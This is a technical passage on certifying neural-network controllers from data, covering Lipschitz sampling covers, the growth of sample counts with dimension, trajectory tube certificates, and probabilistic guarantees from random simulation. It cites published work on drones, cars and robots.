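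As stated, the condition fails near the equilibrium. Δv = 0 at the equilibrium, so Δv is at least −L_Δv τ at any sample within τ of it. This is the λ = 0 problem again. In *Data-Driven Stability and Optimality Certificates for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, Montenegro, Leudo and Sanfelice exclude a neighbourhood wider than ε and prove only that trajectories end up close to the target set. Their theorem allows a set of possible successors and uses the worst one, so it also covers bounded disturbances.

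*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020) brought the ε-cover argument to barrier functions in continuous time. There is no next state in continuous time, so the condition limits the rate at which a function h may fall:

q(x, u) = ∇h(x) · f(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, which has the role of λ. The method records states x_i and controls u_i from a safe expert and requires q(x_i, u_i) ≥ m at each of them. If the recorded states form an ε-cover with ε ≤ m/L_q, where L_q is the Lipschitz constant of q for a fixed control, then q ≥ 0 on the whole covered region. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020) extends this to systems that also make sudden jumps, such as a walking robot's foot striking the ground, with separate margins and sample densities for the continuous motion and the jumps. It concedes that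 using the expert's control in place of the best one may be conservative.

The continuous-time condition is harder to certify for neural networks because q contains the gradient of h, so L_q depends on how fast that gradient changes as well as how fast h changes. The gradients of ReLU and MaxMin networks jump, so in general these networks have no finite L_q. The gradient-norm-preserving networks described earlier suit the discrete-time check, which needs only L_V, but not the continuous-time one. Even for smooth networks, Lindemann and colleagues knew of no general way to bound the gradient's Lipschitz constant except by sampling, which gives only an estimate.

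Lindemann and colleagues extended the condition to imperfect models and camera measurements by subtracting a bound on each error from q. They then learned a lane-keeping function for a car in the CARLA driving simulator. The state had four components, including the distance from the lane's centre and the heading error, and the required margin was m = 0.01. With L_q = 1, every state would need a sample within 0.01 of it. Their procedure accepts a function once it meets the conditions "satisfactorily", because meeting all of them may be impossible in practice, so the simulation tests the training method but does not complete a certificate. They also advise having the expert demonstrate how to move away from the unsafe set, since a stronger inward push raises q without making h steeper.

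Montenegro and colleagues include the sampling condition in training. They bound the network's Lipschitz constant with a semidefinite condition like LipSDP's and treat the margins as variables, so the optimiser has to find a function that is steep enough to decrease and smooth enough for the given ε. They warn that a solution may not exist if the samples are sparse or the dynamics have a large Lipschitz constant, and they don't establish when one does exist.

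When Zhi and colleagues find no certificate that covers all the noise, they bound the probability of staying safe instead. They computed lower and upper bounds for four simulated systems. Requiring the barrier condition over several steps rather than one reduced their verification effort by 25 per cent on average.

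## How many samples does a certificate need?

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If every state in a box with sides of length 5 must lie within 0.0034 of a sample, a grid needs about 10⁶ points in two dimensions, 3 × 10¹⁹ in six and 7 × 10⁴⁰ in twelve. Rearranging the samples barely helps, because if a proof uses only sampled values and a Lipschitz constant, the samples must be dense enough to rule out a narrow dip between them. Uneven spacing, tighter constants and curvature bounds reduce the count considerably, but published certificates of this kind cover at most three or four state variables.

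### Counting grid points

Divide the box into cubes of side d and put a sample at the centre of each. A cube's corners are its farthest states from the sample, half a side away along each of n axes, so their distance is (d/2)√n. An ε-cover therefore allows d = 2ε/√n, and a box with side s needs

N = ⌈s√n / (2ε)⌉ⁿ

samples, where the brackets mean rounding up. The table uses s = 5 and ε = 0.0034, which come from a two-dimensional test described below, and assumes a computer that checks a billion samples per second.

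| Dimensions | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 1 millisecond |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 4.7 × 10¹² | 78 minutes |
| 6 | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1,100 years |
| 12 | 7.5 × 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10²⁴ years |

Halving ε multiplies the number of samples by about 4 in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve. A Lipschitz bound that is twice the true constant has the same effect, so a loose bound that hardly matters for the car can rule out a certificate for a drone.

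A large margin helps for the same reason. If the checked condition holds by enough that ε can be 5 per cent of the box's side, six dimensions need only 25⁶ samples, about 240 million, but twelve still need 35¹², about 3 × 10¹⁸.

### Why a better arrangement hardly helps

Suppose a function q has Lipschitz constant at most L and equals m > 0 at every sample. We want to prove that q is never negative. Let z be a state whose nearest sample is at distance r, and consider the function

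q̃(x) = min{ m, m − L(r − ‖x − z‖) }.

This function has Lipschitz constant L and equals m at every sample. At z it equals m − Lr, which is negative if r > m/L. Since q̃ and q have the same values at the samples, no valid proof based only on those values and L can succeed unless every state lies within m/L of a sample.

The balls of radius m/L around the samples must therefore cover the box, and their total volume must be at least the box's volume. If v_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, this gives

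N ≥ (sL/m)ⁿ / v_n.

For s = 5 and m/L = 0.0034, any arrangement needs at least 7 × 10⁵ samples in two dimensions, 2 × 10¹⁸ in six and 8 × 10³⁷ in twelve. In twelve dimensions, even the best arrangement therefore needs at least about a thousandth as many samples as the grid.

*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* gives a more precise count for finding a function's maximum with a certified error of at most ε. For a constant function, a single evaluation finds the maximum, but the proof takes about (L/ε)ⁿ evaluations. For a general function f, the best possible count is proportional to

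∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)ⁿ,

up to a logarithmic factor, as long as L is larger than f's true constant. With f = −q, most of the samples have to go where q is close to its minimum.

The lower bound weakens as L approaches the true constant, because a dip can fit only where the function is less steep than L allows. For f(x) = L‖x‖ on a ball in two or more dimensions, two evaluations are enough. Gradient-norm-preserving networks benefit from this when we check the sign of V̂, but the benefit may disappear when we check the next state. The one-step condition tests q(x) = V̂(F(x)) − (1 − λ)V̂(x), which can be flat even if V̂ is steep. For the robot on the table, V̂ has slope 1 everywhere, but with λ = 0.5, q is 0.5 at every state. The Lipschitz bound on q is 2, so it allows steep dips that q does not have.

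A verifier that reads the network's weights can rule out such dips directly, but this may still take exponential time. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that the time to certify the zero level set of a shallow network grows as Nᵈ for N neurons and d inputs. With two inputs, going from 32 to 64 neurons roughly quadrupled the median time.

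### Wider spacing away from the boundary

A uniform cover uses the spacing required by the most difficult states everywhere. In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Mulagaleti and Del Prete let the spacing increase with the value of the barrier function. With the sign converted, they require

V̂(F(x_i)) ≥ (1 − λ) V̂(x_i) + δ

at every sample, for some δ ≥ 0. From this they prove a weaker condition at all states,

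V̂(F(x)) ≥ (1 − λ′) V̂(x), with λ ≤ λ′ ≤ 1.

They divide the set into bands according to V̂. Let c be the lowest value in a band, and let x lie within ε of a sample x_i in the same band. The earlier Lipschitz bound for the one-step condition then gives

V̂(F(x)) − (1 − λ′)V̂(x) ≥ δ + (λ′ − λ)c − L_V(L_cl + 1 − λ′)ε.

The right-hand side is nonnegative if

ε ≤ (δ + (λ′ − λ)c) / (L_V(L_cl + 1 − λ′)).

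The term (λ′ − λ)c permits wider spacing inside the set. At a sample, the system keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its value, but the certificate requires it to keep only 1 − λ′. This difference grows with the value, so at the boundary, where c is zero, only δ is left. Choosing λ′ = λ gives every band the same spacing. Choosing λ′ = 1 requires only invariance and allows the widest spacing.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete tested the rule on a two-dimensional system with a time step of 0.1 seconds. States within 0.4 of the origin or more than 2.8 from it were unsafe, and the invariant set had to contain the ring between radii 1.2 and 2. They trained a barrier network with two layers of ten neurons on 20,000 samples, together with a small controller network. For verification they used λ = 0.2, δ = 0.01, L_cl = 1.4325 and L_V = 1.6854. At λ′ = 0.4, the rule gives a spacing parameter ε of 0.0034 at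 the edge of the certified set, where V̂ is 0.0086, and about 0.06 near V̂'s maximum of 1.003.

| λ′ | Samples, one band | Number of bands | Samples, several bands | Time with several bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 32 | 273,676 | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 20 | 139,697 | 9.7 s |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 11 | 111,581 | 5.7 s |

The bands reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 19. The method places each edge at the lowest value that the system could have one step after the previous edge. Evenly spaced bands also helped, but consistently needed more samples than these. Runs with more bands took longer, because the program generates points in a larger region and discards those outside the band. The sample counts don't include the discarded points.

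These runs are not strict proofs, because L_cl is estimated as the steepest ratio among sampled pairs of states, which Mulagaleti and Del Prete describe as a lower bound. If the true constant is larger, the cover may be too coarse. A provable bound of twice their estimate would reduce ε at the edge to 0.0019 for λ′ = 0.4, and a uniform cover would need more than three times as many samples. That number is practical in two dimensions, so a rigorous version of this test is probably feasible.

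Discarding grid points just outside a band leaves another gap, because a state just inside the band may then have no sample within ε. A strict version would keep those points and allow for their slightly lower values.

The bands' effect on the sample count in higher dimensions depends on where the volume lies. For V̂ = 1 − ‖x‖ on a ball of radius 1, with the same δ, λ and λ′ = 0.4, infinitely many bands would reduce the count by a factor of about 12 in two dimensions and 19 in twelve. The factor hardly grows because most of a twelve-dimensional ball lies near its boundary, where the spacing must remain small. Mulagaleti and Del Prete also derive a count for random samples, which they acknowledge increases exponentially with dimension.

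### Adding samples where a check fails

The spacing rule above fixes the sample density in advance. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, instead choose samples during the search. Their method can evaluate the dynamics but has no formula for them, and it assumes a known Lipschitz bound. A learner proposes a Lyapunov function, and a verifier tests the decrease condition region by region. Where the existing samples are not enough to decide whether the condition holds, the program evaluates the dynamics at a new state and passes the result to the learner. The search ends with either a valid function or a proof that the chosen family of functions contains none.

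Hsieh and colleagues' method needed a few thousand samples for systems with two and three state variables. In the best case, it used less than 0.01 per cent as many samples as an earlier method with evenly spaced samples, which needed 9 million for a two-dimensional oscillator. Part of the improvement comes from estimating how fast the Lyapunov function falls, without first approximating the whole dynamics. The method can also use a separate Lipschitz bound for each region. In a system with n state variables, halving a region's constant relative to the global one reduces its sample count by a factor of 2ⁿ.

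This method may be less useful for a safety value. An exact safety value satisfies the one-step condition with no margin along most of the boundary, so checks there would keep failing and adding samples.

Samples can also represent regions that are longer in some directions than in others. *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems* (2016) uses hyper-rectangles, which have much the same effect as rescaling the axes.

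### Making the constant smaller

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) reduces the Lipschitz constant of the certificate itself. It studies systems with random noise and proves that, with probability at least ρ, a policy reaches a target without entering an unsafe set. The proof uses a positive function R that is at most 1 at the initial states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at the unsafe ones, and that falls on average at every step until the system reaches the target. A positive quantity that falls on average has a probability of at most 1 − ρ of ever growing from 1 to 1/(1 − ρ), which gives the guarantee.

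If the initial and unsafe sets are a distance D apart, R has to climb between them, so its Lipschitz constant is at least

(1/(1 − ρ) − 1) / D.

For ρ = 0.999999 and D = 1, this is 999,999. Badings and colleagues instead train the logarithm of R, which only has to reach ln(1/(1 − ρ)), or 13.8. This makes the condition on the average stricter for a given function, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. In their tests, the benefit of the smaller Lipschitz constant outweighed this drawback.

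Badings and colleagues also tighten the product bound by weighting the neurons. Suppose one input feeds two neurons with weights 1 and 10, and these feed the output with weights 1 and 0.1. If we measure changes by adding up their absolute values, the layers have norms 11 and 1, so the product is 11. But the large weight leads to a neuron with little influence on the output. Counting changes in that neuron at a tenth of their size reduces the product to (1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1) × 1 = 2. The best neuron weightings can be found in one pass from the output back to the input. The result also bounds the slope along each state variable separately, so a mesh could be coarser along variables with smaller bounds.

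Their program computes a bound in 0.2 seconds. LipBaB, a solver that keeps improving its bound until it is exact, gave a first bound 40 per cent larger on average and usually took more than 100 seconds to beat theirs. Speed matters because training changes the network, and each new candidate needs a new bound. Salamati and colleagues point out a related circularity for barrier functions of the form xᵀPx. They need the Lipschitz constant to compute P, but the constant depends on the size of P. Networks built with a fixed Lipschitz constant avoid this circularity for L_V, but not for the dynamics.

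The verifier of Badings and colleagues refines its mesh only when refinement might help. If the condition fails at a sample, no finer mesh can repair the certificate, so the verifier returns that state to the learner. If the condition holds at the sample but with too little margin to cover the surrounding cell, the verifier splits the cell. In an early version of the paper, this approach used several orders of magnitude fewer points than a uniform mesh for a three-dimensional system.

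The next table gives average times for a pendulum with two state variables and a triple integrator with three. A dash means that at least three of ten runs exceeded 30 minutes.

| Method | Pendulum, ρ = 0.8 | Pendulum, ρ = 0.999999 | Triple integrator, ρ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm and tighter bounds | 77 s | 137 s | 454 s |
| Logarithm only | 226 s | 218 s | 1,197 s |
| Tighter bounds only | 108 s | – | – |
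| Neither | 721 s | – | – |

In a preliminary test with four state variables, the full method succeeded for probabilities up to 0.9999 within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs. Four appears to be the most state variables for which anyone has completed a certificate of this type. Besides sampling, the verifier propagates intervals through the network to bound the certificate within each cell. For certificates based only on sampled values and Lipschitz constants, the largest published dimension appears to be three, in the experiments of Hsieh and colleagues.

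### Using the gradient at each sample

A Lipschitz bound allows q to fall at its steepest possible rate from every sample. If q is smooth, a program can compute its actual gradient there. Let H bound how fast the gradient changes per unit of distance. At distance r from a sample x_i,

q(x) ≥ q(x_i) − ‖∇q(x_i)‖ r − ½Hr².

The improvement is greatest at a local minimum, where the gradient is zero and the margin is often smallest. A sample there with margin m covers a radius of √(2m/H) instead of m/L. With m = 0.01, L = 3 and H = 10, the radius grows from 0.0033 to 0.045. In twelve dimensions, the larger ball has 3 × 10¹³ times the volume of the smaller one. The improvement is smaller if q reaches its minimum on the edge of the region, because the gradient may not be zero there.

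The number of samples still grows exponentially with the dimension n. A smooth dip of radius about √(m/H) can fit between samples undetected, as the sharp one could, so the count grows as (1/m)^{n/2} instead of (1/m)ⁿ as the margin m shrinks.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* derives bounds on the second and third derivatives of networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. The simplest case is a network w · tanh(Wx + b) with one hidden layer. Its matrix of second derivatives is WᵀDW, where D is diagonal and contains each output weight times the second derivative of tanh. That derivative is at most 0.77 in absolute value, so H is at most 0.77 if W has norm at most 1 and no output weight exceeds 1 in absolute value.

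The paper uses these bounds to split the state space into regions and check many of them at once on a graphics processor. It reports much faster verification on six simulated systems, including a planar quadrotor and a robot arm. The activations must be smooth, which excludes ReLU and MaxMin. In the discrete-time check, q also contains the next state, so the dynamics must be smooth in the state. The policy need not be smooth if the sampled control is held fixed within each ball.

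### Splitting the system into parts

If a system consists of independent parts, engineers can certify each part separately and add the sample counts instead of multiplying them. A twelve-dimensional system made of six independent pairs of variables would need six grids of 1.1 million points, or 6.5 million in total, instead of 7 × 10⁴⁰. Ten robots like the one in the earlier example, each on its own table, have twenty state variables. The 0.25 m grid certified one robot with 69 evaluations, so ten robots need at most 690.

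The parts may also affect one another to some extent. Suppose part j has state x_j and a set S_j, and its policy keeps it in S_j as long as every other part is in its own set. If all parts start in their sets, they are all still there after one step, and by repetition forever. Each part can therefore treat the others as a bounded disturbance. If their influence can shift its next state by at most b, the sampled check becomes

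V̂_j(F_j(x_i)) ≥ L_V(L_cl ε + b),

where F_j gives the next state without that influence.

For one robot, V̂ after a step exceeded the required value by 0.176, so its neighbours could shake its table enough to move it by up to 0.17 m per step. More samples reduce the term with ε but leave b unchanged, so this approach fails for strongly coupled parts. Including the neighbours' states in the grid would remove b but bring back the extra dimensions.

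A shared constraint can prevent the split even when the dynamics are independent. If the robots share a table and must not collide, whether one robot's position is safe depends on where the others are. Giving each robot its own area of the table makes separate certificates possible again, but excludes many safe arrangements in which the robots enter each other's areas.

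## Does following whole trajectories certify more than checking one step?

A trajectory certificate follows a simulated run to a target and bounds how far nearby or disturbed runs can stray from it. It can prove that a state and a small ball around it are safe without an accurate value network or checks elsewhere in the safe set. This works well when the target is a few steps away, but the bound grows exponentially with time. Over longer times, a one-step check with an accurate value function may certify states that the trajectory certificate cannot. The trajectory certificate also covers only the time until arrival, unless the system can stay safely in the target.

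### A tube around one simulated run

To certify the states within ε_x of a state x̄₀, Li and colleagues run the learned policy from x̄₀ for up to T steps without disturbances and record the states x̄_t and the controls. They then bound the distance between x̄_t and the state of a system that starts elsewhere in the ball, receives the same controls and meets disturbances of size up to ε_d. If f changes by at most L_fx per unit of state and L_fd per unit of disturbance, one step turns a gap Δ into a gap of at most L_fx Δ + L_fd ε_d. After t steps the gap is at most

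Δ_t = L_fx^t ε_x + L_fd ε_d (1 + L_fx + … + L_fx^{t−1}).

The balls of radius Δ_t around the states x̄_t form a tube that contains every such run. As before, r is positive exactly in the target and ℓ exactly where the constraint holds. The certificate succeeds if, at some step t ≤ T,

r(x̄_t) − L_r Δ_t > 0, and ℓ(x̄_s) − L_ℓ Δ_s > 0 at every step s ≤ t.

Li and colleagues also multiply these terms by powers of γ to get a lower bound on their discounted reach-avoid value. This multiplication does not change the outcome of the test.

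Neither condition contains the critic or its Lipschitz constant, so an inaccurate critic cannot invalidate the certificate. The conditions also do not depend on the policy's Lipschitz constant, because every run in the tube uses the recorded controls. A poor policy misses the target and certifies fewer states, but it cannot produce a false certificate. Choi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Learning of Safety Certificates*, list distributional shift as a limitation, since the policy may meet states unlike those in its training. For the same reason, this shift should reduce the number of certified states without affecting soundness. But the certificate can be false if the model is wrong or the disturbance bound is too small.

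The braking car is a favorable case for this method. The target is a speed below 1 m/s at more than 0.5 m from the wall, so r = min{1 − v, d − 0.5}. From (50, 20), four seconds of full braking lead to (10, 0), where r = 1. With L_fx = 1.618, an initial radius of 0.1 grows to 0.69, leaving a target margin of 0.31. The distance to the wall exceeds the tube's radius at every step, so one four-step simulation certifies the whole initial ball. The one-step check needed a cover of the entire invariant set and failed at standstill.

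### Exponential growth

With L_fx = 1.1, an initial radius of 0.1 grows to 0.42 after 15 steps and 1.74 after 30. If disturbances can also shift the state by 0.01 per step, the radii are 0.74 and 3.39. Shrinking the initial ball does not reduce the part of the radius that disturbances add. Even without disturbances, doubling the horizon from 15 to 30 steps requires an initial radius 4.2 times smaller to keep the same final radius. In twelve dimensions, covering a region then takes about 28 million times as many balls.

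The formula is also pessimistic, because it assumes that every deviation points in the direction that grows fastest and then reduces the margins as fast as possible. For the car, the certificate fails at an initial radius of 0.15, where the tube's final radius is 1.03. But the speed error does not grow under fixed braking, so the car would reach the target from any state within almost 1 of (50, 20).

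### Searching for the worst run

Li and colleagues' second certificate uses second-order cone programs, which are convex optimisation problems that can include limits on the length of a vector. The unknowns are the starting state within the ball, the disturbances, and the states that follow. At each step, linear upper and lower bounds on the dynamics restrict the next state. The solver finds the smallest value of each target or constraint function over all permitted runs. If these minima are all positive, every run reaches the target and satisfies the constraints.

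This removes the Lipschitz allowance for r and ℓ. It can also replace the round tube with a set that is long only in the directions where errors grow. But the engineer has to describe the target by linear inequalities and the constraints by suitable quadratic ones, or use smaller sets that have such descriptions. Solving the programs also takes longer than evaluating the Lipschitz formula.

In Li and colleagues' drone race, one drone has to overtake another on the way to a gate. It reaches its target when it is ahead of the other drone, flying faster, and within 0.3 m of the gate's centre line both sideways and vertically. It must also avoid the downwash from the other drone's propellers. The safe region around that airflow is not convex, but finding the smallest horizontal separation is still a convex problem. The solver first computes the largest possible height difference, which determines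 how much horizontal separation the drone needs. This is slightly cautious, because the largest height difference and the smallest separation may not occur in the same run.

We can estimate how much the cone programs gain here. We assume each step lasts 0.1 seconds, as in *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026), which simulates the same race. The overtaking drone alone then makes L_fx at least 1.051. Li and colleagues certify balls of radius 0.1 and let the other drone's acceleration vary by up to 0.1 m/s², so the tube's radius is at least 0.29 after ten steps and 0.32 after eleven. Every state in the target is within 0.3 of the target's edge, so the Lipschitz certificate cannot confirm an arrival later than step ten.

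The disturbance acts only on the other drone, but the round tube adds it to the sideways position of both. A cone program treats the drones separately and bounds the overtaking drone's sideways error at 0.18 m after 15 steps, which is within the 0.3 m limit. From step 29 on, even this exact bound exceeds 0.3 m, because fixed controls cannot correct an initial speed error.

### The drone and highway experiments

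The drone race has twelve state variables, a position and a velocity along three axes for each drone. In the second experiment, a highway simulation with ten state variables, a car overtakes one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. The certification horizons were 15 steps for the drones and 30 for the highway. Li and colleagues measured how often their learned policy reached the target safely under random disturbances, and compared it with constrained reinforcement learning methods.

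| Starting states drawn from | Drone race | Drone race, best rival | Highway | Highway, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a large bounded region | 0.7655 | 0.7291 | 0.8782 | 0.7512 |
| the learned set | 0.8889 | 0.8006 | 0.9924 | 0.9566 |
| the cone-certified set | 1.0000 | 0.9948 | 1.0000 | 0.9451 |

In the drone race, the policy failed from about 11 per cent of the states the network marked as positive. Some of these states may be safe under a better policy, but a positive sign alone did not guarantee safety under this one. The policy never failed from the cone-certified states. On the highway, all three rivals did worse from the certified states than from the learned set as a whole, so the certified states were not simply the easy ones.

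Li and colleagues also flew real drones from 50 starting states in the certified set, and the overtaking drone succeeded from every one. They excluded a few crashes that they attributed to low batteries or to natural light disrupting the motion-capture cameras. Excluding these crashes is reasonable when testing a proof that assumes full thrust and a good position estimate, but it means that 50 out of 50 is not the success rate of the complete system.

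These tests ran the learned policy, which picks a new control at every step, but the proof covers only the recorded controls. The policy's controls may differ from the recorded ones when the state is disturbed. A controller can keep the guarantee by following the recorded controls and switching to a new sequence only after certifying it from the current state. This is feasible because both certificates ran at 10 Hz in the two examples, and their computing time grows only polynomially with the number of state variables and the horizon.

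### What the discount changes

The discount factor affects the certified set only through the policy. A small γ rewards early arrival, and in Li and colleagues' experiments the average time to the target rose with γ. Early arrival helps certification because the tube has less time to grow. At L_fx = 1.1, arriving five steps sooner narrows the part of the tube due to the initial error by 38 per cent.

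Li and colleagues used 10,000 random states to estimate the volumes of the learned set and both certified sets at several values of γ. They report that a small γ can shrink the learned set, because numerical errors obscure the nearly flat values described earlier, and that a large γ can destabilise training and worsen the policy. They chose γ = 0.95 for both experiments. For the overtaking drone with 0.1-second steps, this makes γL_f 0.9987, just below the threshold for a Lipschitz value.

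The critic's training error also fell faster at γ = 0.95 than at 0.9999, which Li and colleagues consider a likely benefit of Lipschitz continuity. But a smaller γ also strengthens the contraction, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (2025) extends their continuity proof to changes in a robot's environment, again mainly to support learning. It shows that the value under a fixed policy is Lipschitz in the environment factors too.

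### Where one step certifies more

Li and colleagues' one-dimensional example, x⁺ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + w), shows what fixed controls can cost. The safe part of its target, between −2 and −1, is 1 wide. Even for a single starting state, disturbances widen the tube to a radius of

0.5 (1.01^t − 1),

which exceeds half the target's width after 69 steps. From any state above about −0.25, full control needs longer than that to bring the whole tube into the target. No recorded sequence can therefore certify these states, although the true set extends to 0.5. Cone programs do not help, because in one dimension the tube is already exact.

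A one-step check lets the control respond to each disturbance. With the exact discounted value at γ = 0.99, about 6,000 samples are enough to certify every state up to 0.4 and to certify steady progress towards the target. But a network error of about 10⁻⁴ eliminates the margin, as calculated earlier, whereas the trajectory certificate works with any critic.

Chaining trajectory certificates recovers much of the loss. Once the states up to −0.25 are certified, they can serve as a wider target for the states above them, and the controller measures the state again when it arrives there. In this example, a second round can certify states up to about 0.23, and a third up to about 0.42. But each round requires a cover of the whole region that the next tube might enter, so the number of samples again grows exponentially with the dimension.

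Another remedy is to compute the reachable sets with the feedback controller included, as Shen and Chou do in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. They find existing tools often too conservative or too slow for online planning. Their method handles neural networks both as models and as controllers. It runs in parallel and is differentiable, so training can in principle adjust a controller to keep its reachable sets small.

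### After arrival

The task of reaching a target safely ends on arrival. In the drone race, the overtaking drone succeeds once it is ahead, faster and in the corridor, even if it would hit something a second later. Smith and colleagues observed that the reachability policy does not necessarily keep the drone in the target, and they give this as the reason for the policy's lower success rate when used alone. They switch to a planning controller as soon as the drone reaches the target.

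The one-step invariance check has no such end point. A reach-avoid certificate also guarantees safety indefinitely if some control can keep the system in the target without violating the constraint. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) points out that the whole reach-avoid set is then also invariant, and typically larger than the target. The car's near-standstill is such a target, so its four-step certificate proves safety for all time. An engineer could likewise certify a small invariant set with a one-step check and use trajectories to extend it.

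Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, avoid the separate target for robot motions already known to converge. Their value is the worst margin along a simulated run of a fixed policy, and stability conditions let them stop the simulation after a finite time. They prove that the resulting set is the largest invariant part of the obstacle-free region under the undisturbed motion. They also tested the method on a robot arm. The result assumes a fixed motion, so the method does not search for a better control.

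### One ball at a time

Trajectory certificates suit online use because a robot needs to certify only the states near its current one. Certifying a whole region in advance still requires covering it with certified balls. For a twelve-dimensional box with sides of length 1, a grid of balls with radius 0.1 needs about 10¹⁵ certificates. Computing them at ten per second would take more than three million years.

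Smith and colleagues therefore check only a slice of the state space during the race. At every step, they test 468 horizontal positions of the overtaking drone against the other drone's current state. They also replace the Lipschitz tube with the largest deviation seen in 158 simulated pairs of nearby starts, which is less conservative but makes the guarantee probabilistic. On a desktop graphics processor, the complete control computation took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100-millisecond time step. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) also simulates only the disturbance-free run. It assumes a bound on how far disturbances can move the system's position, lowers the margins to account for that movement, and combines the result with a probabilistic guarantee.

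## What do random samples guarantee without a Lipschitz constant?

Random samples can guarantee that at most a small share of the states in a set are unsafe. If about 16,000 random simulations all succeed, we can claim that at most 0.1 per cent of the set fails, with a one-in-ten-million chance that the samples were misleading. The number of simulations needed is the same for two state variables as for twelve. But the states that fail can still fill a large region, since in twelve dimensions 0.1 per cent of a ball's volume can be a smaller ball with 56 per cent of its radius. A Lipschitz constant can rule out such a region, but then the number of samples again grows exponentially with the dimension.

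### Raising the level until the failures stop

A learned value V̂ also defines a policy, which picks the control that raises V̂ fastest. Simulating this policy from a state x shows whether it keeps the margin ℓ positive for a time T. A success proves that x is safe over that time, but a failure does not prove that x is unsafe.

Let δ be the largest V̂ at any state from which the learned policy fails. Every state with V̂ > δ is then safe. Finding δ exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* estimates it by sampling, starting with the whole state space:

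1. Draw N random states from the set where V̂ exceeds the current level, and simulate the policy from each.
2. If any run fails, raise the level to the highest V̂ among the failed starting states and return to step 1.
3. If no run fails, stop.

The networks came from DeepReach, which trains networks with sine activations on the continuous-time safety equation. In one test, a car with three state variables drove at constant speed and had to steer around a disc. When training was deliberately cut from 100,000 epochs to 8,000, four rounds of sampling raised the level to 0.37. Of a million random states checked above that level, three failed. With full training, the final level was −0.0016, so the correction slightly enlarged the safe set. In a nine-variable system of three such cars that had to avoid one another, the correction removed 26 per cent of the learned safe set.

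A single level for the whole state space excludes more safe states than necessary when the errors are concentrated in one part of it. The undertrained network's failures clustered around one heading, but the higher level removed safe states at every heading. Sorting the states into ten groups with a second network, and finding a separate level for each, recovered 35 per cent more volume.

### How many clean runs are enough?

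Suppose that more than a share p of the states in a set fail. Each random state then avoids failure with probability below 1 − p, so N independent states all avoid it with probability below (1 − p)^N. To keep this probability at or below β, we need

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁷, N is 16,111. Making p ten times smaller takes ten times as many samples, but making β ten times smaller takes only about 2,300 more. The original method uses a looser formula, which gives 75,683 samples for p = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, while the exact rule needs 36,823.

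A bad set can pass in any round of the level correction. If each round uses fresh samples and there are at most M rounds, the probability that any bad set passes is at most Mβ. Smith and colleagues use a similar procedure to enlarge the certified region during a drone race, shrinking a candidate ball until a batch of runs succeeds. They claim a guarantee only for the final batch and leave the full procedure to future work, but the same argument applies to the full procedure. With their β of 0.001 and ten rounds, the risk is at most one per cent.

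Their guarantee is much weaker than Lin and Bansal's because they use p = 0.1 to keep the number of samples at 158. For their global certificate, this 0.1 is a share of all sampled starts, not just the certified ones, so if a fifth of the starts were certified, half of those could be unsafe. The proof also needs the limits on how far trajectories spread to hold at all time steps at once, but the 158 samples establish each limit separately. For a 30-step run, the theorem they cite would require 739 samples to establish all the limits together.

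### Accepting some failures

Stopping only when no run fails makes the result sensitive to a few bad states. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow k of the N runs to fail. With probability at least 1 − β, the failing share is then at most the p for which

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) p^i (1 − p)^{N−i} = β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of N samples. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true share is p. Setting k = 0 gives the earlier rule. For example, a check of the corrected set for the three cars found five failures in a million runs. At β = 10⁻⁷, this limits the failing share to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 35 times better than the 0.001 guaranteed before the check.

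In a later test on the three cars, Lin and Bansal ran 3,684,118 simulations with β = 10⁻¹⁶. The largest set with no failures in simulation had a volume of 0.56, with a guarantee that at most 0.001 per cent of it fails. Accepting 731 failures increased the volume to 0.81 and the bound to 0.026 per cent. An engineer who picks the best of 1,000 levels after seeing the results should multiply β by 1,000, which here raises it to only 10⁻¹³.

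Whether 731 known failures are acceptable depends on the use. Lin and Bansal also reduce the number of failures by retraining V̂ on the worst margins from the simulations. The loss weights cautious errors a thousandth as much as optimistic ones. The table gives the volumes recovered at p = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

| System | State variables | Volume before retraining | Volume after |
|---|---|---|---|
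| Three cars avoiding collisions | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

Some of the rocket's successful runs briefly leave the region used for training. The network gave the starting states of these runs poor values, although the policy it produced worked well from them. Retraining corrects this kind of error, but it cannot certify a state from which the policy fails.

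### The link to conformal prediction

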